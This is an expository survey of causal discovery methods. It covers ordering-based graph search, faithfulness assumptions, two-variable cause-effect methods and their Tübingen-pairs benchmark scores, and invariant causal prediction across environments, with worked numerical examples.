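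Much of FLOP's speed comes from reusing earlier results. Moving a variable one place in the ordering changes the list of possible causes for only two variables, so FLOP starts from their previous causes. It also updates the matrix calculation behind each score instead of redoing it. Updating takes about k² operations for k variables, while redoing the calculation takes about k³. On graphs of 100 variables, FLOP was more than 100 times faster than BOSS, an earlier method that also searches over orderings.

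FLOP uses the time it saves to search further. When no move helps, it swaps a few randomly chosen variables in the best ordering so far and restarts from there. On data simulated from Alarm, a medical monitoring network of 37 variables, FLOP recovered the exact equivalence class in 2% of datasets without restarts, 74% with 20 restarts and 82% with 100.

The starting order also matters. In a long path, X1 → X2 → … → X50, variables far apart are almost uncorrelated. If two of them come first in the ordering, the search may miss the link that this ordering requires between them. FLOP therefore starts with the two most strongly correlated variables, then repeatedly adds the variable that the earlier ones explain best.

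Even a search that finds the best-scoring graph can miss the true one. On one family of networks, in which a few variables have very many neighbours, FLOP with 20 restarts found a graph that scored at least as well as the true one in 76% of datasets, but recovered the true equivalence class in only 6%. On dense graphs of 25 variables, an exact method that always finds the best score recovered the true class in only 58% of datasets, even with 50,000 cases in each. Wienöbst and colleagues conclude that for linear models the search is no longer the main obstacle, and that the field needs scores that favour the true graph in samples of realistic size.

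### Is faithfulness the right assumption?

FLOP's score uses only variances and covariances. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that methods like this rely on covariance-faithfulness, an assumption researchers have mostly overlooked. It requires that two variables have zero partial correlation given a set exactly when that set d-separates them in the graph. Like faithfulness, it makes the Markov equivalence class identifiable if there are no hidden confounders. The two assumptions are equivalent when the variables are jointly normal.

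In general, neither faithfulness nor covariance-faithfulness implies the other. If the noise in the cancelling example is not normal, X2 and X3 remain uncorrelated but are no longer independent. The distribution is then faithful but not covariance-faithful, and a method that uses a sufficiently sensitive independence test would keep the edge that a correlation-based method deletes.

For the reverse case, Kugler and colleagues construct a model in which X2 determines only the sign of the noise in X3, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X2 and X3 are independent given X1, although their partial correlation is not zero. The example proves that conditional independence does not rule out an arrow, but it is weak evidence against faithfulness in practice. Reversing the sign of symmetric noise leaves its distribution unchanged, so no experiment that sets X2 would alter the distribution of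 X3, and the arrow affects only what would have happened in an individual case.

Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers treat faithfulness as fundamental and rarely mention covariance-faithfulness out of convention. Nobody can test either assumption without knowing the graph. The classic proof that violations have probability zero concerned linear models with normal noise, where it supports both assumptions equally. Covariance-faithfulness also does not require linear relations or additive noise. For example, it holds in the chain X1 → X2 → X3 with X2 = X1³ + N2 and X3 = X2 · (1 + N3), where the noise terms are standard normal. The justification for FLOP could therefore extend to many nonlinear systems, which may be why it still works well on data that violate its stated assumptions.

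There is still a reason, other than convention, to prefer faithfulness to covariance-faithfulness. Replacing a variable with its logarithm cannot change which variables are independent, but it can change which partial correlations are zero. Covariance-faithfulness may therefore hold for a concentration and fail for its logarithm, although the causes are the same. It also fails when a relation is strong but symmetrical. For example, the square of a normal variable with mean zero depends entirely on that variable but is uncorrelated with it. This argument supports faithfulness only when the tests can detect any form of dependence. It does not support methods that also assume linear relations, because whether a relation is linear also depends on the scale.

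Kugler and colleagues add that researchers usually pose the problem without any information about time, although they often know which variables came first. This knowledge can make both assumptions unnecessary. If X1 is known to precede X2 and X2 to precede X3, and there are no hidden confounders, each arrow can be settled by testing whether its two variables are still dependent when all the other variables that precede the later one are held fixed. In the cancelling example, X2 and X3 have a covariance of −1 once X1 is fixed, so the test would keep the arrow that PC deleted.

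## Telling cause from effect with only two variables

With only two variables, there is no third variable to condition on, so tests of conditional independence cannot show which one is the cause. Methods for two variables instead use the shape of the joint distribution, and they all assume that only certain kinds of equation could have produced it.

Data on two variables always fit both causal directions when the equations are unrestricted, as Mooij and colleagues show. If X and Y are continuous, each case can be given a percentile, its position in Y among the cases with the same X. The percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever X is, so it is independent of X, and X and the percentile together determine Y. This gives a valid structural causal model in which X causes Y. Ranking X among the cases with the same Y gives an equally valid model in which Y causes X.

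### Straight lines, and noise that is not normal

Suppose X and N are each −1 or 1 with equal chance, and Y = X + N. Someone who has records of X and Y but not N can fit one line that predicts Y from X and another that predicts X from Y.

Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1. The residual is Y − X, which is N, so it is −1 or 1 with equal chance whatever X is. Regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2, because the covariance is 1 and the variance of Y is 2. The residual is then X − Y/2:

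| Y | How often | X | Residual X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/2 | −1 or 1 | −1 or 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

The backward residual averages 0 at every value of Y, so it is uncorrelated with Y, and no curve would fit better than the line. But it is not independent of Y, since it is always 0 when Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0. A linear model in which Y causes X would need noise that is independent of Y, so only the model in which X causes Y fits.

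If X and N are standard normal instead, the backward residual is still (X − N)/2, but it and Y are now jointly normal. Zero correlation therefore makes them independent, and both directions fit, as with models 1 and 2 in the first section. Going from X and N to X + N and X − N turns the scatter plot by 45 degrees and stretches it evenly. The four points of the coin example form a square, which ends up tilted, while the round cloud formed by two independent standard normal variables stays round.

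LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model that Shohei Shimizu and others published in 2006, generalizes this. Suppose Y = aX + N, where a is not zero and N is independent of X. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) explains that X can also be written as bY + M, with M independent of Y, if and only if X and N are both normal. If either is not normal, a linear equation with independent noise fits only in the direction from X to Y.

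The result extends to any number of variables. If all relations are linear, the noise terms are independent and not normal, and there are no hidden common causes, the joint distribution determines every arrow in the graph, even if faithfulness fails. In the previous section's example, where two effects cancelled and PC deleted a true edge, LiNGAM could in principle recover all three arrows if the noise were not normal.

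Even in the linear normal case, the graph is identifiable if all noise terms have the same variance. If Y = X + N, with X and N independent standard normal variables, the backward model needs variance 2 for Y and 1/2 for the noise in X, so the assumption rules it out. But the assumption holds only in particular units. Recording Y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its noise variance by 10,000, and Peters and colleagues warn that the result is therefore of no use in many applications.

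### Curved relations

In an additive noise model, Y = f(X) + N, where f can be any curve and N is independent of X. As X changes, the distribution of Y moves up or down but keeps its shape. In the backward direction, the distribution of X given Y usually changes shape as Y changes. Mooij and colleagues illustrate this with a standard normal X and Y = tanh(X) + noise, where tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near −1 and 1. When Y is about 0, X must lie fairly close to 0. When Y is 1 or more, X could be anywhere along the flat part, so its spread is wider. No equation of the form X = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y, can reproduce this change in spread.

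Patrik Hoyer and others proved in 2009 that additive noise models are identifiable except in special cases. For a given curve and noise distribution, the distributions of X that also allow a backward model lie in a three-dimensional space, while the space of all distributions is infinite-dimensional. Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen sorted the exceptions into five classes the same year. One is a linear relation with a normal cause and normal noise. The other four require a matched pair of unusual distributions. For instance, a linear relation is ambiguous if the log densities of X and N are each the sum of a linear and an exponential term, and the exponents fit the slope exactly. Under their conditions, a curve that takes the same value at two different points, such as a U shape, is never ambiguous. If X and N are both normal, only a straight line is ambiguous.

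These exceptions are as rare as the exact cancellations that faithfulness rules out, but in both cases near-exceptions are hard to tell from exact ones in a finite sample. If the relationship is only slightly curved and the noise is nearly normal, the causal direction is identifiable, but detecting it may take an enormous sample.

Peters and colleagues proved that such results carry over from pairs to larger graphs if the condition holds for each cause and effect with suitable other variables held fixed. Their algorithm, RESIT, regresses each variable on all the others and measures how strongly the residuals depend on them. A variable that causes nothing else should have residuals independent of the other variables, so RESIT puts it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats.

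### Noise that is not simply added

Whether noise is additive depends on the scale. For example, if Y is X times a positive noise term, the noise becomes additive only after taking logarithms. The post-nonlinear model allows for this by assuming Y = g(f(X) + N), where g is any invertible function, such as the response curve of a sensor. Zhang and Hyvärinen proved that this model is also identifiable outside five exceptional classes, which include the linear normal case. It is harder to use in practice because a researcher must estimate g as well as f.

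In a location-scale model, Y = f(X) + g(X) · N, where N is noise and g is always positive, so X can affect the spread of Y as well as its level. Spending on restaurant meals, for example, rises with income and also varies more among the rich. Earlier work has shown this class to be identifiable except in pathological cases, according to *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (Klippert, Huynh and Marx, 2026). Subtracting the mean of Y given X and dividing by the standard deviation of Y given X cancels everything that depends on X and leaves a standardised version of N, so the noise can be recovered without knowing f or g exactly.

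More general models describe more real data, but they also make it easier for the wrong direction to fit. In the coin example, Y could cause X through X = Y/2 + s(Y) · M, where M is −1 or 1 with equal chance. This backward model reproduces the data perfectly if s is 1 when Y is 0, and 0 when Y is 2 or −2. Requiring the scale s to be positive excludes this model, but a scale of 0.001 in place of 0 would fit nearly as well. A linear model with plain additive noise could easily reject the backward direction.

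### From two regressions to a decision

In practice the test of direction has four steps:

1. Regress Y on X, using a method that can follow a curve, and compute the residuals. For a location-scale model, divide them by the estimated spread.
2. Do the same for X on Y.
3. Test whether the residuals of Y are independent of X, and whether the residuals of X are independent of Y. Correlation is useless here, because a good regression removes it in both directions. The usual measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which checks whether cases that are close together in one variable also tend to be close together in the other. With a suitable measure of closeness it is zero only if the two are independent.
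4. Choose a direction, or abstain.

Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery*, lay out the last step as two hypothesis tests with four outcomes:

| | The test rejects Y → X | The test does not reject Y → X |
|---|---|---|
| **It rejects X → Y** | Abstain: the assumed form is probably wrong | Choose Y → X |
| **It does not reject X → Y** | Choose X → Y | Abstain: too few data, or an ambiguous case |

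Most programs instead compare the two measures of dependence and return the direction with the smaller one, even if both directions fit poorly. One reason is that an estimated curve is never exactly right, and its errors leave the residuals slightly dependent on the true cause, so a standard test may reject the correct direction. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theory for setting the test's threshold, so they assumed that exactly one direction fits. They proved that, under this assumption, choosing the direction with the smaller HSIC value gives the right answer in large enough samples. But a method that makes this assumption cannot report that neither direction fits.

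### The shorter description

The backward model also needs more bits to describe the data. In the coin example, X and N take one bit each to record and together determine Y, so the forward description takes 2 bits per case. In the backward direction, Y has three possible values with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so recording it takes 1.5 bits on average. The residual also takes 1.5 bits, for a total of 3. The extra bit is information that Y and its residual share, and recording them separately stores it twice. Mooij and colleagues give the equivalent equation for continuous variables, and some methods use it directly, choosing the direction with the smaller total entropy instead of testing for independence.

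Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf gave a more general argument in 2010, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They assumed the principle of independent mechanisms, under which the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into the effect. Describing the two separately therefore takes no more length than describing them together, and the total cannot be longer than for the distribution of the effect plus the backward conditional, which is the distribution of the cause given the effect. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, however, so every practical method uses a substitute, and their result does not guarantee that the same inequality holds for the substitute.

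SLOPE (Marx and Vreeken, 2017) describes each variable as a function of the other plus errors, counts the bits each description takes, and picks the direction with the shorter one. *One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) uses a cruder tool, an ordinary file compressor. The program rounds both variables to 256 levels, sorts the cases by X, lists the step from each value of Y to the next, and compresses the list. If Y is a smooth function of X plus a little noise, the steps are small and the list compresses well. The program then repeats this with X and Y swapped and picks the direction with the larger relative saving.

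Information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) deals with pairs that have almost no noise, where there are no residuals to test. Suppose Y = X², with X uniform between 0 and 1. The curve is flat near 0, so many values of X land on small values of Y, and Y is densest where the backward curve, √Y, is steepest. If Y caused X, this match would have to be a coincidence. IGCI measures the match by averaging the logarithm of the slope over the data. Here the average is ln 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31 in the forward direction and +0.31 in the backward direction, and IGCI selects the direction with the negative average. When both variables are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to choosing the variable with the lower entropy as the effect.

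The rule assumes that the coincidence is absent in the true direction. If X still causes Y = X² but has density 2x, its values are most common where the curve is steep, and Y is uniform. The forward average is then ln 2 − 0.5 ≈ +0.19, so IGCI gives the wrong direction, from Y to X. IGCI can also give a different answer when each variable is scaled to fill the range from 0 to 1 than when each is scaled to have a variance of 1.

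### The Tübingen pairs

To test these methods on real data, researchers need pairs of variables whose causal direction they already know. Mooij and colleagues collected 100 such pairs, now known as the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine, engineering and economics. The pairs include altitude and temperature at weather stations, and the age and weight of abalone, a sea snail. The researchers based each direction on what is known about the pair and wrote a justification for it.

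Many pairs come from the same dataset. The abalone records, for example, pair age with four weight measurements that rise and fall together. Mooij and colleagues therefore weighted the pairs so that each dataset counts once, which leaves the equivalent of 37 independent pairs.

They ran 37 variants of the additive noise and IGCI methods on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers. The original additive noise method, which uses the HSIC test, chose the right direction for 63 ± 10% of them. Random guessing on 37 independent pairs has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so 63% is only 1.6 standard errors above chance, even before correcting for the number of variants tried. With that correction, an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant. Simulated data offer some further support. The HSIC-based variants scored between 63% and 85% across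 the real pairs and four simulated collections, even though the noise in most of the simulations was not additive.

IGCI did less well than earlier reports of around 80% accuracy had suggested. Adding random noise a billionth the size of each variable's standard deviation reduced two of the original versions to chance. Real measurements are rounded, and the many repeated values distort the formulas' results. One of the best IGCI variants on the real pairs used only the ratio of each variable's standard deviation to its range. Naming the variable with the larger ratio as the cause tended to be right on those pairs, but did no better than chance on the simulated data. Some of the success on the Tübingen pairs may therefore come from what people choose to measure and how they measure it, rather than from any trace of the causal mechanism.

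Later papers reported higher accuracies, but each on its own selection of pairs and under its own rules. In June 2026 Stienstra ran several methods under one protocol, with the official weights, no tuning, and a decision on every pair:

| Method | Accuracy under the common protocol | Published or commonly quoted |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| File compressor | 76.0% | – |
| RECI | 70.7% | 77.5% |
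| IGCI, scaled by range | 66.1% | – |
| IGCI, scaled by variance | 54.5% | – |

SLOPE's published score excludes the pairs on which it abstained. Stienstra got 81.7% when scoring only the pairs SLOPE answered. SLOPE skipped only two pairs, but they must account for between 5% and 6% of the total weight to change the score this much. Abstaining is sensible, but it is a mistake to compare the result with that of a method that had to answer every pair. RECI picks the direction with the smaller regression error, and Stienstra traces the 77.5% reported for it to a misreading of another method's score on simulated data.

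The study is a preliminary working paper whose author also wrote the file compressor, so its ranking calls for some caution. The table scores SLOPE and the compressor on the same 100 pairs, but the protocol otherwise uses 102. The RECI score relies on the type of curve that its inventors had found to work best on real data, and fixing the type in advance gives about 63 to 65%. The differences at the top are also too small to mean much. SLOPE was right on 73 of the 100 shared pairs and the compressor on 67, a gap that chance could easily produce.

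Stienstra also reports a test that the compressor failed. A noise-free relation that works equally well in both directions should give no clue to which variable is the cause, so accuracy should be about 50%. Instead it averaged 28%, with 78% for one curve and 0% for another. The compressor evidently responds to how a curve's shape interacts with the rounding, as well as to any causal asymmetry. It also needs a lot of data, since its accuracy was at chance with 30 cases per pair and at most 61% with 250.

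### Simulated pairs and real ones

LOSCAR, which Klippert and colleagues released in October 2026, applies the four-step procedure to the location-scale model. It estimates the mean and the spread with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many prediction tasks with tabular data, and measures the spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of Y at each X. LOSCAR uses TabPFN only for regression, not to judge the direction. It then compares the two HSIC tests and returns the direction in which the residuals look more independent of the supposed cause.

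LOSCAR identified the causal direction correctly for an average of 90.0% of pairs across 19 benchmarks, the highest of the methods compared. Nearly all of these benchmarks are simulated, and 11 consist of pairs generated with additive, location-scale or multiplicative noise, the kinds the model assumes. It averaged 98.5% on those 11 and scored 71.7% on the 99 Tübingen pairs used in the comparison.

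| Method | Average over 19 benchmarks | Tübingen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LOSCAR | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| ROCHE (location-scale, heavy-tailed noise) | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| SKEWD (location-scale, skewed noise) | 84.6% | 46.0% |
| LOCI (location-scale, normal noise) | 84.5% | 60.8% |
| CAM (additive noise) | 75.1% | 57.8% |
| QCCD (description length) | 67.6% | 77.1% |

A method's average score is a poor guide to its performance on real data. QCCD has the lowest average in the table but almost the best score on the real pairs, while SKEWD gets every pair right on ten of the simulated benchmarks and does no better than chance on the real ones. Ten years after the 63% result, the best scores on the Tübingen pairs are in the high seventies, and researchers have been able to use those pairs to develop their methods throughout that time.

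### When a hidden variable causes both

All of these results assume that one of the two variables causes the other and that nothing else causes both. Suppose a hidden Z causes both, with X = Z + N1 and Y = Z + N2, where Z, N1 and N2 are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal chance. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1/2. The residual is −1 or 1 when X is 2 or −2, but −2, 0 or 2 when X is 0, so it depends on X. By symmetry, the same happens in the other direction. Given enough data, a procedure that can reject both directions would do so, while one that must choose would pick by chance. If Z, N1 and N2 were normal, both directions would fit.

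A hidden common cause can also produce a clear but wrong answer. Suppose an accurate thermometer stands outside an ice-cream shop, and the records contain its readings and the shop's sales but not the temperature itself. The readings almost perfectly match the temperature, so sales equal a function of the reading plus independent noise. The four-step procedure will conclude that the reading causes the sales, even though heating the thermometer to raise its reading would not change sales.

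Benchmarks rarely test for this. One of Mooij and colleagues' simulated collections adds a hidden common cause about as influential as X, and LOSCAR gets 82% of those pairs right. But X still causes Y in every pair, so there is always a right direction. Mooij and colleagues say they do not claim their methods can tell an effect from a hidden common cause.

Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which X causes Y and 500 in which a hidden variable causes both. On the second group, the compressor's choice of direction was no better than chance, as expected when neither variable causes the other. Its scores were also much weaker, with a median of 0.013 against 0.082 for the direct pairs. Among the quarter of all pairs with the strongest scores, 96% were direct. SLOPE's confidence score did not separate the groups at all. A weak compressor score might therefore indicate a hidden common cause, but this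 is one simulation, and small samples or heavy noise presumably weaken the score too.

Linear models with non-normal noise allow a firmer check. Prakash and colleagues describe tests by Daniela Schkoda and Mathias Drton of whether such a model fits a pair of variables, with or without a hidden common cause. The tests sort the Tübingen pairs into those where a linear model is tenable, those where it is tenable only with one hidden common cause, and those that probably need a nonlinear model.

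### How much confidence a direction deserves

Most of these methods return a direction with no measure of uncertainty. Some researchers bootstrap them, which means drawing new samples from the data with replacement, running the method on each, and counting how often it returns the same direction. But if the true relation is curved, LiNGAM may choose the wrong direction in nearly every sample, so a high count doesn't show that the direction is correct.

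Prakash and colleagues count how often each of the four outcomes occurs across resamples, instead of recording only a single answer. A researcher might find that 60% of the samples favour X → Y and 35% reject both directions, which suggests a problem with the model that a count of directions alone would hide. The team also describes a related method for additive noise models that returns a confidence set, which may contain one direction, both or neither. An empty set means the model does not describe the data. Konstantin Genin and Conor Mayo-Wilson have shown that, under common assumptions, there may be no method whose error rate shrinks evenly across all cases, but that weaker guarantees are possible for methods that may give no answer or withdraw an earlier one.

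With a large enough sample, a strict test will reject any simple model. Prakash, Xia and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal Discovery via Statistical Power (CDSP)*, accept that the model is somewhat wrong and compare how badly it fails in each direction. If the model is linear and the relation is slightly curved, the true direction fails only because of the curve, while the backward direction also fails because its noise is not independent. CDSP measures how far each direction exceeds the threshold for rejection, relative to the sampling error, and chooses the one that exceeds it by less. On 100 of the benchmark pairs, its rate of false discoveries was about 18% lower than LiNGAM's. In simulations, the advantage shrank as the curvature increased, and the assumption behind the method failed when the misfit was severe.

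CDSP also reports a support probability, the share of resampled datasets in which the same direction is chosen. A value near 0.5 means the data hardly favour either direction, and its inventors call 0.9 or more very strong support. The support probability measures how stable the choice is, and it equals the chance of being right only if the assumptions hold. For the thermometer and the ice-cream shop, it would approach 1 as more records were collected.

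## Learning causes from data gathered in different environments

More records from the ice-cream shop, however many, would not show that the thermometer's reading has no effect on sales, but replacing the thermometer might. Suppose the new one reads three degrees too high. A reading of 30 now means 27 degrees, so the shop sells less at that reading than it used to, although its customers have not changed. If they had been responding to the reading itself, sales at a reading of 30 would have stayed the same.

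A change of conditions can leave a mechanism intact while shifting other conditional distributions, as with the weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Those other distributions usually mix several mechanisms. For instance, sales at a given thermometer reading depend on how customers respond to the temperature and on how the thermometer responds to it, so a change in either can shift the relation between sales and the reading.

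Such a change doesn't have to come from an experiment. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, consider whether violent computer games make pupils aggressive. Some governments may have banned the most violent games, and some schools may have introduced measures against aggression. Data on pupils before and after a ban, or in schools with and without the measures, then come from different environments.

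### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method for finding the direct causes of one chosen variable, the target Y, among a list of candidates. Invariant causal prediction, or ICP, has five steps:

1. Label each case with its environment. The label must not depend on Y or on anything that Y affects.
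2. Choose a set S of candidate variables and fit one regression of Y on S to all the data together.
3. Compare the residuals between environments. If their mean or variance differs by more than chance would explain at significance level α, reject S.
4. Repeat this for every possible set, including the empty set, for which the test compares Y itself between environments.
5. Report the variables that belong to every set that passed.

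A slower version of the test fits the regression without one environment and checks how well it predicts the cases there.

The guarantee follows from step 5, because the method reports only variables that belong to every set that passed. The true direct causes form one of the sets, and a valid test at the 5% level wrongly rejects that set at most 5% of the time. When that set passes, every reported variable is a direct cause. The method therefore reports only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. This holds however many sets are tested, and accepting a wrong set can only shorten the list. ICP also gives a confidence interval for the size of each effect by merging the intervals from all the sets that passed.

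The guarantee does not require faithfulness, or any knowledge of which variables changed between environments. It does require that

- the environments do not alter Y's own mechanism,
- no hidden variable affects both Y and its direct causes, and
- the regression has the right form, such as a straight line with normal noise.

A variable that Y cannot affect can split an observational dataset into environments. Peters and colleagues studied 4,739 American pupils to find what causes people to complete a university degree. They compared pupils who lived less than 10 miles from a four-year college with those who lived further away. Of the 8,192 subsets of the 13 candidate variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test, and the empty set did not. Only two variables had a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero. A high test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a degree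 lowered it. Both results are plausible, but nobody knows the true causes. The analysis also assumes that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree, which is doubtful because students who live near a college can save money by living at home.

### Two environments and three variables

Suppose Y = X1 + noise and X2 = Y + noise, so that X1 causes Y and Y causes X2. Both noise terms have variance 1. X1 has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, and nothing else changes. With unlimited data, the regressions of Y are:

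| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | variance of Y: 2 | variance of Y: 5 | rejected |
| {X2} | Y ≈ 0.67 X2, residual variance 0.67 | Y ≈ 0.83 X2, residual variance 0.83 | rejected |
| {X1} | Y ≈ X1, residual variance 1 | the same | passes |
| {X1, X2} | Y ≈ 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2, residual variance 0.5 | the same | passes |

The slope on X2, the covariance of Y and X2 divided by the variance of X2, is 2/3 in the first environment and 5/6 in the second. X1 is the only variable in both sets that passed, so ICP correctly reports {X1}.

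With finite data, {X2} can be hard to reject. A single regression on equal numbers of cases from both environments has a slope of 7/9, and its residual variances are about 0.70 in one environment and 0.85 in the other. With 100 cases per environment, chance alone often produces a difference this large. If the test accepts {X2} by mistake, ICP reports no causes, because {X1} and {X2} have no variable in common.

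The set {X1, X2} passes the test even though X2 is an effect of Y, because the two mechanisms linking the three variables are the same in both environments. The variance of X1 changes, but this has no effect once X1 is fixed. If the noise in X2 had variance 3 in a third environment, the regression there would be 0.75 X1 + 0.25 X2, and the test would reject the set.

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that when the environments differ enough, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its descendants. A passing set may therefore include irrelevant variables, and the direct causes are the smallest set that passes. The result holds under two conditions. Changes in the causes must be strong enough to rule out any set that omits one of them, and changes further down the graph must rule out any set that contains an effect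 of Y. The example meets only the first condition, but ICP still gets the right answer because the intersection removes X2.

Adding X2 halves the residual variance, so an effect can be a useful predictor. It may not remain useful in a new environment, and this problem also motivated invariant risk minimisation, a related method for neural networks.

### Gene deletions in yeast

The best-known test of ICP on real data used measurements of gene activity in yeast. Peters and colleagues had data on 6,170 genes from 160 unmodified samples and from 1,479 strains that each had a different gene deleted. They treated the unmodified samples as one environment and the strains as the other. ICP required only this division into two groups, not a record of which gene was missing in each strain.

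The researchers split the strains into three blocks so that they could test predictions on data that hadn't produced them. They used two blocks to look for the causes of each gene's activity, then checked the predictions against deletions in the third. They also left out any strain in which the target gene itself was missing. A prediction that gene A affects gene B counted as correct if B's activity, in the strain without A, fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in unmodified yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs met this criterion, so random guesses would be right about that often.

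ICP made eight predictions that the researchers could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would usually get none or one right. The other methods, including two that search for a whole graph and two based on correlation, each got one or two right among their eight strongest predictions. When the researchers relaxed the requirement on how well the regression had to fit, ICP made 21 predictions, and nine were correct.

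The criterion does not separate direct from indirect effects, so the six successes may not be direct causes. ICP's answers were much better than chance, but it gave few of them, given that there were thousands of target genes.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, returned to the yeast experiments with an updated dataset that had 262 unmodified samples. Their method gives each set of genes a probability of being invariant, instead of accepting or rejecting it. To do this, it compares the fit of a single regression for all environments with the fit of a separate regression for each environment. If a set is invariant, the single regression fits almost as well. The method then reports the genes that are probably in the invariant set. It made 371 correct predictions, against 67 for ICP, and had the highest precision of all the methods compared.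 However, it found only 27 of ICP's 67 correct predictions.

Giving up the intersection also removes ICP's guarantee. The posterior probabilities are easiest to interpret when only one set is invariant, but Patel's result implies that there are usually several. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that two environments may not be enough to identify a single set, and that their approximation then represents the alternatives poorly. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) instead estimates each variable's coefficient in each environment and treats the variable as invariant if its coefficients are close together and not zero.

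### Empty and wrong answers

ICP returns no causes if the environments are too similar. With a single environment, the empty set always passes because there is nothing to compare. Disturbing an effect of Y can rule it out as a cause, but cannot reveal the real causes. In the example above, if only the noise in X2 had changed, the variance of Y would have been 2 in both environments, so the empty set would have passed and ICP would not have returned X1.

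In linear models with normal noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the direct causes if every variable other than Y is disturbed on its own in some environment, or if the noise in all of them changes at once. Sometimes a single change to the right cause is enough. But effects can cancel, as they did in the example that misled PC. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + noise and X2 = −X1 + noise. X1 then cancels out, and Y depends only on its own noise and the noise in X2. If the noise in X1 and X2 has the same distribution, holding X1 at 0 in one environment and X2 at 0 in another leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set passes although both variables cause Y.

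In simulations with ten candidate variables, Wu and colleagues found that ICP usually returned an empty set with few environments, but recovered the exact set almost every time with 20. Real studies seldom have 20 environments with enough data in each.

A hidden confounder usually leads to an empty answer too. Suppose an unmeasured variable H affects both X1 and Y, with X1 = H + N1 and Y = X1 + H + N2. H and N2 have variance 1 in both environments, and N1 has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The regression slope of Y on X1 is 1.5 in the first environment and 1.2 in the second, so the test rejects {X1}. The variance of Y also rises from 6 to 9, so the test rejects the empty set as well, and no set passes.

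The effect can still be recovered from the data. Subtracting b·X1 from Y leaves a remainder with variance (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² · Var(N1) + 1, which is the same in both environments only if b = 1, the true effect. Peters and colleagues describe a version of ICP that searches for such a coefficient, but this generally requires trying a grid of values for every set of variables. The method also fails if the confounder changes too. In *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025) prove that the effect is identifiable under certain conditions when a single parameter differs between environments, but not when the noise distributions of both the treatment and the hidden confounder differ.

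If the environments alter Y's mechanism, the true causes fail the test as well. For example, one hospital may use a looser definition of recovery than the others. When only a few environments are likely to have this problem, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set of variables if it passes in all but that number of environments, whichever ones they are. More sets then pass, so the method identifies fewer causes.

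The method can give a false answer when the test rejects the true set of causes but accepts another set. Peters and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the reported variables are then still ancestors of Y, meaning direct or indirect causes. A badly calibrated test is a more practical danger. In one of Patel's simulations, two natural test designs that allow for curved relations rejected the true causes in 49.3% and 100% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. One groups observations by their predicted value of Y, which is too crude a summary of the candidate variables. The other predicts the environment from those variables, and its predictions become almost certain when the environments are very different. The differences that make environments informative therefore also make them hard to compare. Patel's preferred test had error rates between 6% and 9%.

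Computation is a further limit. The number of possible sets doubles with each added candidate variable, and Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that the difficulty is not specific to ICP. Even with linear relations, two environments and exact covariances, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables gives the same regression in both environments. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows polynomially with the number of variables.

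Researchers therefore shorten the list of candidate causes first. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues selected ten candidates for each gene by ordinary regression and considered sets of at most three. If this step discards a true cause, the test can't recover it. In simulations with 450 variables, Wu and colleagues found that ICP almost never recovered the exact set of causes after such a selection, even with 40 environments.

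### One graph from several contexts

ICP finds the causes of one variable, assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in every environment. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022) point out in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* that running ICP on each variable in turn would not give a whole graph. This is because the environments would not differ if every variable's mechanism were the same in all of them.

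Joint causal inference, developed by Mooij and colleagues, instead adds the environment to the graph. Researchers pool all the data and add context variables that describe where each case came from, such as whether a ban was in force. Then they run a standard discovery algorithm, such as FCI, on the combined data. An arrow from a context variable to a measured one means that the context changes the measured variable's mechanism, so the algorithm can find which mechanisms change as well as the graph.

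The method adds a third variable to a two-variable problem that conditional independence cannot solve. Let C be the ban, X the hours a pupil spends on violent games, and Y the pupil's aggression. If X causes Y, the graph is the chain C → X → Y, so C and Y are dependent but become independent once X is fixed. If Y causes X, or a hidden trait causes both, X is a collider, so C and Y are independent but become dependent once X is fixed. If X causes Y and a hidden trait also affects both, C and Y are dependent whether or not X is fixed. So if aggression falls after the ban, but is the same before and after it among pupils who play for the same number of hours, the games cause aggression and no hidden trait affects both.

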